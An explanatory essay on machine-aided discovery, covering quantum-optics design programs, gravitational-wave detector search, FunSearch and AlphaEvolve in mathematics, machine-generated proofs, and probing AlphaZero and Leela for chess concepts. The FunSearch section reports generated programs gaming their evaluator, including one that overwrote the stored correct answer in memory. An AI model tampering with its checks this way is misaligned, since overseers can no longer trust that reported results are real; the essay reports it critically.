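One group of physicists has made simplification part of the search itself. Their work began with a result that looked like a mistake.

In March 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student of Anton Zeilinger, was running a program, later known as Melvin, that designs experiments with *entangled* photons, particles of light whose properties stay linked when they are apart. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that Melvin randomly arranges laboratory components, each of which has a known mathematical effect on the incoming light. The program computes the final quantum state and reports it if it has the right kind of entanglement. It also adds useful set-ups to its toolbox as components for later attempts.

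Krenn tells the story in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Suppose a crystal produces two photons that are both red, both green or both blue, with the outcome undetermined until someone measures them. Physicists call this three-dimensional entanglement. Krenn gave the program two such crystals, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When he came back a week later, the program had found ten.

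Krenn worked out how the program's set-up worked after a few days of discussion with Zeilinger. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's set-up, a single crystal produces all four photons, and their paths run together so that either crystal could be the source. The two possibilities exist in superposition, so the photons' crystal of origin is one more property that can be entangled.

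Leonard Mandel had already used the trick in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about the experiment, and nobody had connected the trick with entanglement. Krenn and his co-authors extended the idea by hand to many other cases and published it in 2017 as *entanglement by path identity*. He says none of the co-authors invented it and that they only analysed what the computer had shown them.

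The program's results then led the physicists to a more general way of describing experiments. They counted the ways to combine photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 for one, two, three and four sources. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of dots joined by lines. That suggested drawing an experiment as a graph, with a dot for each path a photon can take and a line for each source of a photon pair. Krenn says physicists have since used these graphs to predict new interference effects, some of which laboratories have observed. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) also credits automated design with a general construction for photonic quantum gates, the building blocks of a light-based quantum computer.

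### Simplifying until a person can read it

Melvin produced sequences of components through random changes, and scientists needed weeks or even months to work out the principle behind a solution. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced Theseus, a program that searches over graphs instead. The colour of each line in a graph gives the photons' state, and its weight ω gives an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size sets a probability. Amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same outcome can cancel.

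Take four paths, a, b, c and d, and count only the runs in which each path delivers one photon. The photons must come from two lines that together touch every dot once, and there are three ways to choose them. The amplitude for four red photons is

ω(all red) = ω_ab · ω_cd + ω_ac · ω_bd + ω_ad · ω_bc,

where each ω on the right belongs to a red line.

Theseus starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights to minimise

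L = (1 − F) + α · Σ|ω|.

F is the *fidelity*, which equals 1 when the set-up produces the target state perfectly. The second term, in which α is a constant between 0 and 1, pushes the weights towards zero. Once F exceeds 0.95 and the weights are small enough, the program deletes a line and optimises again. It repeats this until it can find no smaller graph that works.

Suppose the target is four photons that are either all red or all green. The search begins with 24 lines and ends with four, which form a square with two opposite sides red and the other two green. The only sets of lines that touch every corner exactly once are the red pair and the green pair, so all four photons must share a colour. The drawing makes it easy to see why the design works.

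Theorists had shown that these sources cannot produce a perfect version with six photons and three colours, because an unwanted mix of colours also always appears. Theseus found a way to make the mix as rare as the experimenter likes. In its graph, each wanted outcome has amplitude ω and the unwanted one has amplitude ω³, so the fidelity is 1 / (1 + ω⁴/3). The fidelity is about 0.98 when ω is 0.5 and about 0.999 when ω is 0.25, but the experiment succeeds only a quarter as often at the lower setting.

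The most reusable idea came from a harder problem. Photon sources emit at random, so physicists would like a *heralded* source, in which extra detectors click to signal that the wanted photons have appeared. But all the extra detectors can also click when no photons come out. This false alarm needs fewer photon pairs than a success does, so it is usually more common.

For a pair with three-dimensional entanglement, Theseus reduced the full graph to a design with eight photons, two for the output and six for the detectors. In the simplified graph, the false alarm can arise in two ways, whose amplitudes are equal and opposite and so cancel. The amplitudes for the wanted outcomes reinforce each other.

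The principle is to give the unwanted event two routes with opposite signs, and a physicist can apply it elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues extended it to entangled pairs of any dimension without running the program again. Theseus used nearly the same method in a ten-photon design for a different state, where the unwanted event lets out a single photon.

The researchers call this understanding, following the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. It also resembles transfer, since people solved new cases without the machine's help. But the people who learned from Theseus had built it, and they already thought in graphs. Testing Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require comparing them with physicists who had spent the same time on these problems without seeing the program's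 solutions.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

The graph notation suits quantum optics. In gravitational-wave detection, Krenn and two physicists from the American observatory LIGO had to analyse the designs piece by piece. A *gravitational wave* is a ripple in space that stretches distances in one direction and shrinks them at right angles to it. LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two arms 4 kilometres long and recombines them. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms, which changes how the light recombines.

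Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a preprint whose journal version came out in 2025. Just ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. To avoid trying them one at a time, the researchers used a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so the same grid can become different detectors when its adjustable numbers, such as mirror transparency, change. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers.

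Their program, Urania, ran a thousand optimisations in parallel and regularly deleted elements that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The score barely changed for long periods, then jumped when the program found a new technique and exploited it fully.

It produced 50 designs that beat Voyager, a next-generation LIGO design. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so any design that still beat it had to have a better layout. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that can pick up events 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it should record roughly 69 times as many events.

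Most of the designs that the researchers examined are unusual in using two lasers, one for each arm. LIGO uses one laser and a beam splitter to feed both arms. In the new designs, the light meets at a beam splitter with two outputs, in the corner of the L. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light leaves the two outputs with opposite signs, but the gravitational-wave signal leaves both with the same sign. A mirror over one output can therefore make the laser light cancel at the other output while the signal adds up. The lasers can also be weaker. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

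An engineer could use that explanation, and the feature probably isn't an accident of one search, because the researchers found it in several designs. The evidence is weaker because the designs exist only in simulation. As precautions, Krenn and colleagues penalised designs that put unreasonable amounts of light through a component, and they calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies because fewer often led to pathological solutions. Presumably, with fewer, the search found detectors that did well at the frequencies it tested and badly in between. Running the designs through an independent simulator would be an inexpensive next step, while building one at full scale would cost a great deal.

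### Programs that people can read

In mathematics, the answer can itself be a computer program. The *cap set* problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose in an n-dimensional grid, with each coordinate 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lie on a line. Lines may wrap round from one edge of the grid to the other. The maximum is four of the nine points in two dimensions, and is unknown in high dimensions.

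FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed procedure uses the priorities to choose the points, an evaluator checks and scores the resulting set, and the model then rewrites the better functions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

A list of 512 points in eight dimensions contains 4,096 numbers, and few people would spot a pattern in it. The FunSearch function that generates such a set fits on a page, so it must use some regularity in the set. A reader can also change a line of the function and see how the set changes. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, said of FunSearch's solutions, "When I study them, I learn something."

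Dharna and colleagues give an example from a variant of the problem, which asks for *admissible sets*, building blocks for large cap sets in high dimensions. The researchers noticed that one high-scoring function used a coordinate's position only through its remainder when divided by 4. With twelve coordinates, the first, fifth and ninth form one group, and rotating the values within a group leaves a point's priority unchanged. They checked and found that the set itself had the same symmetry. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and soon found much larger admissible sets. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of cap sets.

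People saw an idea in one solution and used it to get better ones, although they still needed the machine to find them. The symmetry does not explain the rest of that function, such as why it works to subtract 6.3 from the priority in some cases and 2.2 in others.

Code also gives a search more ways to score well without solving the problem. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, recalls functions that confused the evaluator by altering their own inputs or returning the wrong type of number. In one case the program found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it. Cap sets are easy to check independently, since a computer can quickly test all 22 million triples among 512 points.

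AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, rewrites whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 needs. Anyone can verify this by expanding the formulas, but the expansion doesn't explain why 48 are enough. Later that year, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For some of them, it turned solutions for particular sizes into a formula for every size, which is closer to what a mathematician would call an idea. TTT-Discover, a 2026 system, keeps training the language model on the one problem during the search. Some of what the model learns stays in its network, where nobody can read it, and people get only the winning program.

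### Proofs without understanding

Language models were also writing complete proofs by 2026. *Lean* is a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. Passing this check can show that a theorem is true even if no human has followed the argument, but not that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

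On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

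A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer pointed out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Only ten families came with a summary of the model's attempts. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, which at least give readers an object to examine. In most of the others, any new idea is in the argument, which can be hard to follow. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

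One prominent result is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the result simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's own work by removing some technical difficulties. However, experts had not yet verified the proof, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it. He can use the theorem much as a chess player can copy an engine's move, but someone would have to understand the method before applying it to a different problem.

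The clearest case of a machine-checked proof that people cannot follow comes from outside this release. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean certificate. Mathematicians were still trying to follow it almost two months later, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper may therefore be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

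Some critics think such releases do more harm than good. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution because unreadable papers use up the limited attention mathematicians need to sort good results from bad. The worry about attention is reasonable, but Kim's experience suggests that "pollution" is too strong a word, since a theorem can be useful before anyone has understood its proof.

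Aaronson (2026) is more hopeful in *The Mathocalypse*. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them. Terence Tao made the related point in a lecture that October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Some evidence suggests that ideas from a machine's proof can spread. In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work in both fields. This is the company's own assessment, but other mathematicians can check whether the follow-up papers apply the idea or only cite the result.

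## How can a strategy be read out of a program's internal representations?

Mathematicians can read a machine's proof, even a badly written one, but a chess network produces no text, only the numbers it computes between receiving a position and choosing a move. Researchers can search those numbers more easily for ideas that people already have than for new ones. To find a new idea, they need some other clue about where to look. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices between lines of play as their clue.

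### Probing for known concepts

A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts a concept from the numbers in one layer of a network. Take the bishop pair, the advantage of still having both bishops. A researcher collects many positions, marks each one 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 if not, and feeds the positions to the network. For each position, the layer produces a latent representation z. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b that bring

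w·z + b

as close as possible to the marks. Here w·z means multiplying each number in z by its own weight and adding up the results. If the formula also works on positions that played no part in the fitting, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to read.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted probes for 116 concepts that they programmed themselves and others that they took from the Stockfish engine. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training, which showed when AlphaZero learned a concept and where in the network it computed it. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network. A probe that does better on the trained network than on either of these must be detecting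 something the network learned to compute.

Probes could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Most probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps (out of a million) and then improved quickly. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of each type of piece on each side. After 128,000 steps, the formula's weights had settled near the piece values that beginners learn.

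The probes' errors also suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead a little, even before the tree search begins. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions that it rated too favourably for White, and in all of them Black's queen could be captured. AlphaZero's network had apparently allowed for the capture already, whereas Stockfish leaves such captures to its search.

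A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. For example, McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's measure of piece imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers, but it had almost no weight in their formula for the program's value.

The bigger limitation is that someone has to specify the concept first. To train a probe for the idea behind Qc1, a researcher would need thousands of positions labeled by whether the idea applies, and anyone who could label them would already understand it. The human concepts also seemed to leave a lot out. They generally became no easier to read after about the tenth layer, so the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something not among those concepts. McGrath and colleagues tried splitting the network's activity into recurring components without labels, but most components in the later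 layers remained unexplained.

### Contrasting good and bad lines of play

The study by Schut replaced human labels with the program's preferences. If AlphaZero's search follows one line of play and rejects another, the chosen line presumably has more of something desirable or less of something harmful. The network's numbers should then differ consistently between the two lines.

According to the preprint, Schut and colleagues looked for positions where the difference might be interesting. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a variety of known openings, because the trained program always plays the same game from the same start. They then compared the final program with an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, and kept the 3,974 positions where the two policies preferred different moves. The weaker version was already very strong, so the differences between the two were things AlphaZero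 had learned late in training.

For each position, the researchers ran the tree search and took the *rollout* (a line of future moves and positions) that AlphaZero rated best. They paired it with an inferior rollout from the same tree. To avoid near-ties, they required a gap between the two of at least 0.20 in estimated value or at least 10 per cent in visits. They used rollouts 5 or 10 steps deep.

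They also used inferior rollouts that branch off from the good line after a few moves. Each one adds a comparison, which makes the method less likely to pick up a coincidental feature of one line or blend several ideas. If a concept concerned only one player, they compared every second position, because AlphaZero represents the board from the perspective of the player to move.

### The sparsest vector that separates them

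A *concept vector* v has one entry for each number in a layer, and v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. In layer 19, where the researchers did much of their searching, v has 16,384 entries, or 256 for each square of the board. Write z⁺ₜ for the layer's numbers at step t of the chosen rollout and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the inferior one. Schut and colleagues state the problem as

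minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

The *L1 norm* ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimising it pushes most entries to exactly zero, which fits the researchers' view that a concept should leave out irrelevant information. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

As printed, the problem has a useless solution. If every entry of v is zero, both sides of each inequality are zero, so the inequalities hold, and no other vector has a norm as small. The preprint's appendix names the standard software that solved the problem, but gives no condition that would rule out the zero vector. The usual remedy is to require a margin:

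v·(z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1.

The choice of 1 as the margin doesn't matter, because a margin of 2 would double every entry of v without changing its direction.

A toy case shows how this works. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and two comparisons between good and bad lines give the differences (2, 1) and (1, −0.5). With v = (a, b), the task is to minimise |a| + |b| such that

2a + b ≥ 1 and a − 0.5b ≥ 1.

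The solution is (1, 0), which gives 2 in the first inequality and 1 in the second, with |a| + |b| equal to 1. A negative b would allow a smaller a, but each unit of b would add 1 to this sum and reduce a by only 0.5. A positive b would require a larger a. The method therefore gives no weight to the second number, which rose in one comparison and fell in the other, and keeps the first, which rose in both. Minimising the sum of squares would have given (0.8, −0.4), which uses both numbers and is harder to interpret.

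The method has far more freedom at full scale than in the toy case. As written, the formula derives each vector from a single starting position, so at most a few dozen inequalities constrain its 16,384 entries. Some vector will nearly always satisfy them, so finding one proves very little, since it may fit only that position.

A concept vector may also be too general. AlphaZero chose the good line because it led to better positions, so a vector that represented only "this is going well" would satisfy the inequalities in almost every position. A useful concept vector has to apply to more than one position but not to all of them.

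### Checking the vectors on familiar ideas

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts with known answers. They fitted vectors to some labelled examples and counted how often the inequalities held on the rest. A random vector would satisfy them about half the time. In layer 19, they report that the inequalities held 99 per cent of the time for the presence of a particular piece and 92 per cent for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles. For the presence of a piece, ten examples were often enough. The strategic result is more relevant to unknown concepts, because the vectors in both cases come from pairs of rollouts.

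Stockfish's concepts averaged only 76 per cent, and the vectors for the material balance between the two sides scored between 60 and 80 per cent. This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that Stockfish's material score became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps. A strong network may stop tracking material separately.

The next test was whether the network uses these directions when it chooses a move. The researchers *amplified* a concept by replacing z with

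(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, α sets how far to move towards the concept, and β sets the size of the added part. They settled on β = 0.01, so the addition is never longer than 1 per cent of z. Then they gave the altered numbers to the rest of the network and checked whether its preferred move solved puzzles on that theme.

Amplification could raise the number of puzzles solved, especially for vectors that had done best on the held-out examples. Good and bad vectors received a push of the same size, so the direction must have mattered. A bigger push lowered the score, from 59.4 at β = 0.01 to 40.3 at β = 2 in a tuning run on layer 23.

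This is good evidence that the method can find directions the network uses. But the evidence comes from themes that people had already named and written puzzles for, such as open files and knight outposts. No such puzzles exist for a new concept, so the researchers needed other ways to tell useful vectors from accidental ones.

### Can another network learn the concept?

The first filter tests *teachability*, how much a weaker learner improves on unseen examples of a concept after training on others. The researchers first searched for *prototypes*, positions that show the concept in use. They sampled 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and ran the tree search on them. A position counted as a prototype if v scored the chosen rollout at least as high as the inferior one at every step. Some positions will pass by chance. If the five steps were independent coin tosses, one position in 32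 would pass, and the real share is probably higher because successive positions in a game are similar.

Schut and colleagues then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, because it had to understand chess without knowing the concept. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. Training made the student's policy more like the teacher's by reducing

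KL = Σ π_teacher(m) · log(π_teacher(m) / π_student(m)),

where the sum runs over the moves m in a position. This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when both networks give every move the same probability. It grows large when the student nearly rules out a move that the teacher favours. After training, the researchers counted how often student and teacher preferred the same move in the test positions.

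A weak student will learn something from almost any lesson by a strong teacher, so for comparison the researchers trained other students to match the teacher's policy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, the students trained on prototypes did clearly better on unseen prototypes than the students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play.

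This comparison also guards against the vector that represents "this is going well", because its prototypes would be close to a random sample of positions and should teach about as much as one.

However, students who trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students who trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit must therefore come from prototypes being better lessons in general, perhaps because their plans are clearer. According to the preprint, the students who trained on prototypes improved less on random positions than on the concept's own positions, so at least part of the learning was specific to the concept.

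The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. The paper links that figure to the rule for choosing a student, so the figure doesn't separate concepts that had no suitable student from concepts that the student failed to learn.

### Is the concept missing from human games?

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and put each layer's numbers in a table with one row per position. The *rank* of the table is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. They treat this rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

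| Rank | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into policy and value branches, and layer 23 is the first layer of the policy branch. AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than human games in layer 19 (about 5 per cent more) and 227 more in layer 23 (about 3 per cent). They have no such surplus in the input, so the researchers conclude that greater variety on the board does not explain the difference.

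They read the higher rank as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, but there is a more mundane explanation. The network learned from AlphaZero's games, so its training favored fine distinctions among positions that arise in those games over distinctions among positions that only people reach. That could raise the rank without adding any idea that a player could use.

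The *novelty score* applies a similar comparison to each vector. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions in each table and ranks them by importance. Call the first k directions from human games h₁ to hₖ and the first k from AlphaZero's games a₁ to aₖ. The score is

min ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²,

where the coefficients β and γ are the ones that reproduce v as closely as possible. The first term measures how much of v the human directions miss, and the second does the same for AlphaZero's. (The published formula takes the directions from the matrix U of the decomposition, but with one row per position, only the columns of the matrix V have as many entries as v.)

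With k = 1 and two-number vectors, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction reproduces the 0.6 but misses the 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction reproduces the 0.8 but misses the 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28, so AlphaZero's games describe this concept better than human games do.

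The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the teachability test. Out of a thousand original vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this one.

The second filter is fairly lenient. A vector can pass even when human games describe it well, as long as AlphaZero's games describe it slightly better. AlphaZero's directions also have an advantage, because the method fits its vectors to lines of play from AlphaZero's own games. That may be why nearly three quarters of the remaining vectors passed.

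### Choosing puzzles and placing the concepts

A chess player can't use a vector with thousands of entries, so the researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. They kept a prototype position only if AlphaZero's evaluation agreed with the results of playing it out and stayed steady along the move sequences they planned to show. The final program and its weaker version also had to choose different moves as best. The researchers discarded positions whose solution was already in published endgame tables.

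Schut and colleagues didn't require the best move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly tactical puzzles and few slow plans. As a result, the examples were occasionally poor lessons. In one drawn position, AlphaZero played Rd1, while the grandmaster wanted Re1 or Ke1. Several other moves were also viable, so the example did little to illustrate the concept, and the researchers count this as a shortcoming of their method.

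To get some idea of what the concepts meant, the researchers built a *concept graph*. They scored how strongly each concept was present in positions from human and AlphaZero games, then tried to predict each concept's scores from the other concepts' scores. If one concept significantly helped predict another, they drew an arrow between the two. To check the graph, they tested a student that had learned one concept on other concepts. It did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after allowing for some concepts being easier.

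In one concept, AlphaZero provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The graph links this concept to *space* (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces. Both links make sense, but neither would help a player find the moves. The graph is also dense, with 791 concepts and 180,609 arrows, or about 228 leaving each concept, so almost any new vector will have some connection to a familiar chess term. Schut and colleagues present the graph as a starting point for understanding their concepts, which seems about right.

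### How safe are the assumptions?

The method assumes that a concept is a direction in the network's activations. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but point out that probes based on it have worked in many kinds of network. They accept that the method may miss concepts the network represents in some other way, but reply that it still finds useful ones. That is a good answer for a project that needs a few concepts to teach, but because of the possible omissions, nobody can use the number of surviving concepts to estimate how much machine-only knowledge exists. The method also looks for one concept behind each plan, and the researchers acknowledge that a plan may involve several.

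Using a network to stand in for a human learner is harder to defend. The student is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same structure and much of the same training, so it may need only a small adjustment to learn a new idea, whereas a grandmaster would have to build the idea from quite different knowledge. The preprint acknowledges that teaching an AI agent "may be inherently different from teaching humans". The test with grandmasters should reveal when the filter has passed a concept that no person can learn, but it can't reveal when the filter has rejected one that people would have found easy, because that concept never reaches them.

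A strategy that counts as novel because it is missing from AlphaZero's encoding of human games may still be known to humans. Players know more than their game records contain. The comparison also uses those records only as AlphaZero encodes them, so the human directions will lack anything players see in a position that the network never learned to represent.

The researchers reply that judging novelty directly would be no more reliable, because a description in words will always resemble older ideas and a truly new concept might need a new term. This is a fair reason to use a measurement, but the measurement compares two collections of games, and only experts can say whether an idea is new to them.

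Results from McGrath and colleagues raise a separate doubt about whether a concept belongs to chess or to one particular network. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many players consider two replies for Black, 3...Nf6 and 3...a6, equally good. AlphaZero's policy gave 3...Nf6 a probability of around 90 per cent in two training runs, but gave 3...a6 nearly as high a probability in two others. Training the same program again can therefore reverse even a very strong preference for one move.

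A concept would be much more convincing if it also appeared in a separately trained network. Outsiders can't look for concepts in AlphaZero because DeepMind keeps its code and games private. Most later work on chess networks has instead used open programs, especially Leela Chess Zero, a reimplementation of AlphaZero.

### Sparse autoencoders

Schut's method finds one vector at a time from selected pairs of rollouts. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to break down everything a layer represents at once. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), the motivation is the *superposition* hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

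A layer with two neurons might represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to two of them, so neither has a clear meaning alone. A sparse autoencoder converts the two neurons' activations into a longer list with one entry per feature. If only the second feature is present, the list should be (0, 1, 0).

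Training the autoencoder means minimising

‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ‖E(x)‖₁,

where x is the layer's numbers, E translates them into the longer list, D translates them back, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm again, and it keeps most entries at zero, so that a few features account for each position.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combined this idea with Schut's contrasts between lines of play and applied it to Leela. It lists the discovery of new strategic concepts among its contributions. But people usually name a feature by looking at the positions that activate it and recognising what they have in common, which favours ideas they already know. For instance, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) chose its autoencoders partly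 by eye, looking for interpretable features. The features it named in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, included the targets and whether a box was already on one.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces parts of a Leela chess network with sparse components that do nearly the same computation, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. That could make a move easier to explain, but the features might all be concepts that chess textbooks already cover.

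*Chessformer* (2026) comes closest to claiming something new. It describes a network design that added over 100 Elo points to Leela and makes it easier to see what the network computes for each square. The features include forks and pins, which every club player knows, and "lesser-known patterns that capture meaningful variation". Those patterns are promising candidates, but strong players would have to judge whether they are new to experts or only lesser-known.

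Sparse vectors have also been put back to their earlier use, finding concepts that people have already named. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) uses them to look for human concepts in a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start. The same principles should apply in both games, so some of what such a network has learned may depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. A concept that a person learned from it might also fail in unfamiliar positions.

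### Looking for look-ahead

Other researchers have studied how a network arrives at a move rather than which concepts it contains. Leela suits this work because it handles each of the 64 squares separately. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters whose only input is the current board.

The main technique is *activation patching*. Researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then transfer the activations for one square from one run to the other. If the probability of the correct move drops sharply, the network was using the information on that square. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Jenner and colleagues applied this to Leela in 2024. Squares where pieces would land later in the winning line were unusually often among those that mattered.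 The network was therefore representing and using future moves without running a tree search. The queen captures that McGrath's probe picked up by chance had already suggested this.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* then examines puzzles in which Leela ends up preferring the wrong move. It concludes, as its subtitle states, that learned priors override look-ahead. A network can apparently work out part of a winning line and still play a more habitual move.

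Switching off the tree search doesn't cleanly separate a network's learned knowledge from its calculation. A policy that still favours a surprising move may have computed a short sequence of moves specific to that position, which leaves less to teach than if the choice came from a general pattern. Patching can help distinguish these cases, but a concept vector alone can't.

Some mechanisms researchers have found are easy to put into words. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a single component in Maia-3, a small chess network, that suppresses aimless knight moves. Avoiding such moves is standard chess advice that experts already know.

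### Has any later method found something new?

None of this later work appears to have produced a concept that experts have confirmed was new to them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* draws the same contrast in its review of earlier research, crediting Schut's study with machine-specific concepts that people could learn and describing the other results as human-aligned concepts, board properties and tactics.

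The same difficulty arises in Go. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) tries to extract knowledge that people could learn from KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It breaks the network's evaluation into contributions from particular combinations of stones. Only a small number of combinations matter, but most of them involve many stones. A player can learn what three stones do together far more easily than what a dozen do, so a short, accurate explanation of the network's evaluation may still be hard to learn from.

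One way around the problem is to look for useful ideas without examining the network's internals. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) presents a method called BinProp that looks for reusable ideas and judges them by how well they separate positions an engine rates as good from those it rates as bad. The paper does not claim that the engine itself uses those ideas. That may not matter to a player who wants to improve, since an idea that reliably identifies good positions is worth learning whether or not the engine uses it. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what AlphaZero has learned, because a method like this could explain an engine's best moves entirely in terms of ideas the engine never used.

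## Did grandmasters learn the concepts taken from AlphaZero?

Tests on networks cannot show whether a person can use an idea, so Schut and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best chess players concepts that had passed their filters. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the published statistics, and learning the concepts is only one of several possible explanations for the improvement.

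### The three phases

In Phase 1, each grandmaster chose a move in each of a set of positions. In Phase 2, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, they also saw a few relevant side variations. In Phase 3, they solved new positions on the same concepts. The researchers randomly split each concept's positions between Phases 1 and 3.

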